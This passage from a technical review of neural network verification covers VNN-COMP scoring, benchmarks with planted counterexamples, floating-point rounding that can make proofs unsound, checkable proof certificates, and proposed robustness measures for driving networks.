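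Counting proofs and counterexamples separately helps because two tools can find the same number of counterexamples but differ in how many properties they prove. On Kaulen's benchmark of certified classifiers, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 11 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN also proved 27 properties, while SuperSimple proved none.

### True and false properties

The traffic-sign benchmark (traffic_signs_recognition_2023) yielded 36 refutations and no proofs in 2026, so a tool that only searched for counterexamples could have won it. Yolo has the opposite problem. No verifier found a counterexample, so a program that printed "verified" for all 72 instances would have earned 720 points, more than the 660 that α,β-CROWN earned with real proofs.

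This suggests testing a benchmark by computing the scores of two useless verifiers, one that always answers "verified" and one that only runs an attack. If either scores close to the top, the benchmark is one-sided. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance benchmark, passes with 139 true and 47 false properties. A perfect attack would score 25 out of 100, and always answering "verified" would score zero.

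### Exposing wrong answers

On vit_2023, the benchmark of small image transformers, the verifier ACT from the University of New South Wales reported proving all 200 properties. α,β-CROWN came next with 123, and no tool produced a counterexample. ACT may be much better on these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. We can't tell which from the results, because the proposers had removed most images on which a strong attack succeeded. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

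ACT made no errors on SAT ReLU, a benchmark with known answers, but the networks there are much simpler than transformers. In 2023 a different tool, Marabou, also reported proving every property in the transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that this result was unsound because of problems with an external solver. This shows that a perfect score on the transformer benchmark needs a further check, but it is not evidence against ACT, which is separate software.

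Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to plant counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find:

1. Draw a random input and label, and choose a secret altered input near a corner of the perturbation set.
2. Train the network to misclassify the secret input by a small margin. A large margin would make it easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, train the network to label correctly the worst inputs that an attack finds, including those from the last 300 rounds of training.
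4. Discard the instance if a much stronger attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, still finds a counterexample.

Any tool that reports a property with a planted counterexample as proved is wrong. The benchmark also includes instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false. The original version had 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

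α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. On two networks with average pooling, both reported false proofs for all ten planted instances when they split on hidden units. Both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the pooling windows never overlap and gave no warning when they did. The developers have since fixed the error. But agreement between two tools is weak evidence of a correct proof if they share the code that computes the bounds.

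Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark takes another approach. It translates logical formulas into networks, so the answers are known before any verifier runs. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". For inputs of 0 and 1, a single ReLU can detect that this clause fails:

max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

This unit outputs 1 when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A second output rules out inputs between 0 and 1. A counterexample then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, as 50 of the 100 formulas are.

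The table gives the 2026 results for both benchmarks. A wrong answer can be a false proof or a missing or invalid counterexample, and the published totals do not separate these cases.

| Verifier | SoundnessBench, right (of 60) | Wrong | SAT ReLU, right (of 100) | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 59 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 53 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 27 | 8 | 100 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 21 | 0 | 89 | 0 |
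| CORA | 14 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 65 | 14 |
| ACT | not entered | – | 51 | 0 |

These benchmarks can expose errors only in the layers they contain. The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, so it could not have exposed the average-pooling error. A driving benchmark should therefore have counterexamples planted in networks with the layers that segmentation and detection use, such as average pooling, upsampling and the maximum over candidate boxes. The same training method should work for these networks. For example, one could train a segmentation network to miss a pedestrian in one secret altered photograph but still find the pedestrian in every other altered version that an attack finds.

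### Matching the driving failure

A property can be formally correct and still miss the failure it is meant to rule out. The easiest way to check is to edit the network's output by hand. The property should reject the output if the edit erases a pedestrian, moves a box onto a neighbouring object, or adds a false pedestrian to an empty lane. It should still accept the output after a harmless edit.

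On a street scene, Carvana UNet's tolerance of 142 wrong pixels would fail the first part of this check. The segmentation design proposed in the previous section fails the second part because it allows a pedestrian to lose only 20 pixels. If the outline of a pedestrian 24 pixels tall and 8 wide shifts sideways by one pixel, at least 24 pixels lose their label, which violates the property. A limit of 28 would allow the shift and still rule out the loss of most of the pedestrian's 192 pixels. The proposer should set the limit from the pedestrian's size before running any verifier, so that the choice doesn't depend on what the tools can prove.

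### One error against many successes

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and subtracts 150 for a wrong one. An unsettled instance scores zero. Each benchmark's scores are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100, and a negative total counts as zero.

On SoundnessBench, each correct answer earned 10 points and each wrong answer lost 150. α,β-CROWN had 59 correct answers and one wrong one, so it scored 440. Vibecheck had 53 correct and none wrong, so it scored 530. After scaling, Vibecheck got 100 and α,β-CROWN got 83, although α,β-CROWN had six more correct answers.

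Errors also decided third place in the regular track. NeuralSAT gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones on the sentence-classifier benchmark, for a total of −3,270 points and a score of zero. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark and finished with 1,814.7 points overall, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6.

The penalty is less strict than it looks. Suppose a tool answers "verified" without a proof, the property is false with probability q, and another tool refutes a false property with probability d. The expected number of points is

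10 − 160qd

If other tools find counterexamples to every false property, guessing that a property holds raises the expected score whenever q, the share of false properties, is below 6.25%. If they find counterexamples to only one in ten false properties, guessing raises it even when q is 60%. On a benchmark where tools can't find any counterexamples, guessing therefore raises the score however large the penalty for a wrong answer is.

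SobolBox shows that this is a practical problem. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports "verified" if none violates the property. Its author calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it received credit for 204 such results and scored 100 on two benchmarks with few inputs. On the image-generation benchmark, its two wrong answers reduced its score to zero.

### Counterexamples and rounding

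When one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the submitted input. However, two programs can get slightly different outputs from the same network and input because of rounding.

Earlier editions allowed for this with a fixed tolerance on the property's constraints, which could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose the constant in the small network from the first section is changed to 2.00005. The smallest output on the square is then 0.00005, so the property y > 0 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, the point (1, 0) would pass as a counterexample. With the same tolerance on the inputs, (1.0001, 0) would also pass, because the output there is negative, even though the point lies outside the perturbation set.

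In 2026 the organisers changed the rule. A counterexample's input must meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. There are then three cases:

- If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and proves every "verified" answer wrong.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns full points but does not count against other tools.
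- Otherwise it counts as a wrong answer.

This is a sensible compromise, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program itself rounds, so cases very close to the limit still depend on its details.

The tolerance is absolute, so its effect depends on what the network outputs. It is negligible for a box edge measured in pixels but could matter for a confidence margin of a few thousandths. With a pixel count like Carvana UNet's, if rounding reverses the two highest scores of one pixel, the count changes by a whole pixel, which is 10,000 times the tolerance. The ramp proposed in the previous section mostly avoids this problem if it isn't too steep.

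### When the car runs a different network

Most verifiers prove a property of an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that such a proof can fail for the network a computer actually runs, because the computer rounds numbers.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of operations and on the precision. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the computer can't store 2⁵³ + 1. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. Similarly, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run.

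An attacker who supplies the network can exploit this by adding a few units that compute such a sum and use the result as a switch. The network would then behave well under exact arithmetic but misclassify inputs on the car's chip. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations in this way, and these networks misled every verifier tested. More exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the proof would still describe the network as computed with exact arithmetic rather than as it runs on the chip.

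A carmaker that trains its own network is at less risk from deliberate switches. The main risk is that rounding pushes an ordinary output past a limit it was already close to. Requiring y > δ instead of y > 0 prevents this if δ exceeds the largest possible difference in y between the ideal network and the deployed one. Measuring the difference on test images only estimates that maximum. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error can be firmly bounded. Other papers, including *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), address the floating-point problem directly.

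Until such methods cover large networks, a driving benchmark should at least specify the numerical precision and software its networks run with. It could also include a few instances that check the same property on the compressed version of a network that would go into a car.

### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but users have to trust a "verified" result unless the verifier also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that this helps because it is feasible to verify a small checker but usually infeasible to verify a large, highly optimised verifier.

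For the small network with the constant 2.8, such a certificate could consist of one split and two linear bounds:

- **First unit off:** y ≥ 32/15 + ⅔x₁ − ⅔x₂, with x₁ between −1 and 0
- **First unit on:** y ≥ 32/15 − 5/3·x₁ − ⅓x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the square, that each bound follows from the upper line for the second unit, and that the smallest values are 0.8 and 0.13. It can do this with exact fractions and without repeating the work of choosing the split, which often takes the most computation.

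Marabou can produce proofs for several types of activation function, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified checker for neural network proofs. The main obstacle is proof size, because a hard instance can need a very large number of splits, and a proof-producing verifier typically also stores many intermediate results that the final proof may not use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes the unused results.

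Large networks pose another difficulty because many verifiers first replace the network with a simpler one that covers its behaviour. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) split the certificate into a proof about the simpler network and a proof that it covers the original, in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. They describe this work as preliminary.

VNN-COMP's organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually. On vit_2023, ACT reported proving 77 more properties than α,β-CROWN, and such proofs would settle whether that result is correct. But a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't account for rounding errors when the network runs in the car.

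### No single best verifier

A carmaker can't assume that the competition's winner will be the best tool for verifying its own network. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with default settings and a limit of one hour per instance. For each dataset, the table shows how many of 2,500 instances on ReLU networks each of six verifiers solved at ε = 0.012.

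| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |

The best tool on digits is not the best on photographs, with or without a GPU. Part of this difference comes from software support, not the quality of the proof methods. All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on digits were technical errors, such as unsupported network structures, rather than timeouts. These errors still matter to someone choosing a tool, although a developer could fix them.

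The tools also settle different instances. VeriNet and Neurify, given half an hour each, together settled 963 instances on photographs, compared with 841 and 915 when each had the full hour. König and colleagues measure this with the *marginal contribution*, the number of instances that would go unsettled without a given tool. This can mislead when tools overlap. If two tools settle the same three instances, each has a marginal contribution of zero, although one of them is needed. The Shapley value corrects for this by averaging a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added. In this example, it gives each tool 1.5.

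The 2026 competition looks much more one-sided, since α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 27 of the 30 benchmarks. But teams adapt their tools to the competition's benchmarks, while König and colleagues deliberately didn't tune theirs. For a new driving network, running two verifiers that share no code is probably worth the extra computation, because it can settle more instances and makes a shared programming error less likely.

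### Measures for segmentation and detection

The competition's points rank verifiers, but a carmaker can't use them to judge how robust a network is. The measures proposed below would make this possible for driving networks, but no VNN-COMP benchmark reports them yet.

The basic figures are the shares of instances proved, refuted and still open. The proved share alone can mislead, as it did for Kaulen's two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. Because some instances were still open, the true share of robust images could be from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wider one, so either network could be more robust.

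**Segmentation** needs a certified mean IoU. The earlier lower bound on class IoU compares the proved pixels A with the reference pixels C and the outside pixels U that might gain the label. Adding up over all photographs gives

certified IoU = Σ|A| / (Σ|C| + Σ|U|)

and the mean over the classes is the certified mean IoU. The mean IoU on attacked photographs is an upper limit on the true worst case, so the difference between the two shows how much remains unknown.

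Like ordinary class IoU, this measure gives a small pedestrian little weight when there is a large one. Suppose one photograph shows a near pedestrian with |C| = 10,000, |A| = 9,000 and |U| = 800, and another shows a distant pedestrian with |C| = 200, |A| = 0 and |U| = 50. The certified IoU over both photographs is 9,000/11,050 = 0.81, although the verifier has proved nothing about the distant pedestrian. The benchmark should therefore also report *certified recall*, the share of pedestrians proved to stay within the limit on lost pixels.

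**Detection** can use certified recall directly, as the share of annotated pedestrians for whom the verifier has proved that a confident, well-placed box with the right class always remains. The total must include pedestrians that the detector misses on the unaltered photograph, or a detector could improve its figure by finding only the easy ones. Recall ignores false alarms, so for both tasks a second figure should give the share of empty areas proved free of false pedestrians.

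These shares fairly describe a network's robustness only if the photographs were chosen at random. If the proposer has removed easy instances to make the benchmark harder, the results are still useful for comparing verifiers but are no longer a fair estimate of robustness.

Statistical certificates belong in a separate column from proofs, with their probabilities stated. NNV and its successor n2v both include a conformal method as well as proof methods, and the competition's tables don't show which method produced which result. The following table uses invented results for 100 pedestrians, ten of whom the detector misses in the unaltered photograph.

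| Change | Proved | Refuted | Open | Certified by sampling (98% of changes, 98% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ε = 1/255 | 60 | 28 | 12 | 85 |
| Blur, up to three pixels | 75 | 20 | 5 | 78 |

For noise, certified recall is 60% and recall under attack is 72%, a gap of 12 points. Sampling certifies 85 pedestrians, so at least 13 of them have a known counterexample. Both results can be true because random noise can miss the counterexamples. But if the table added the sampling results to the proofs, it would count those 13 pedestrians as safe from attack even though an attack that hides them is already known.
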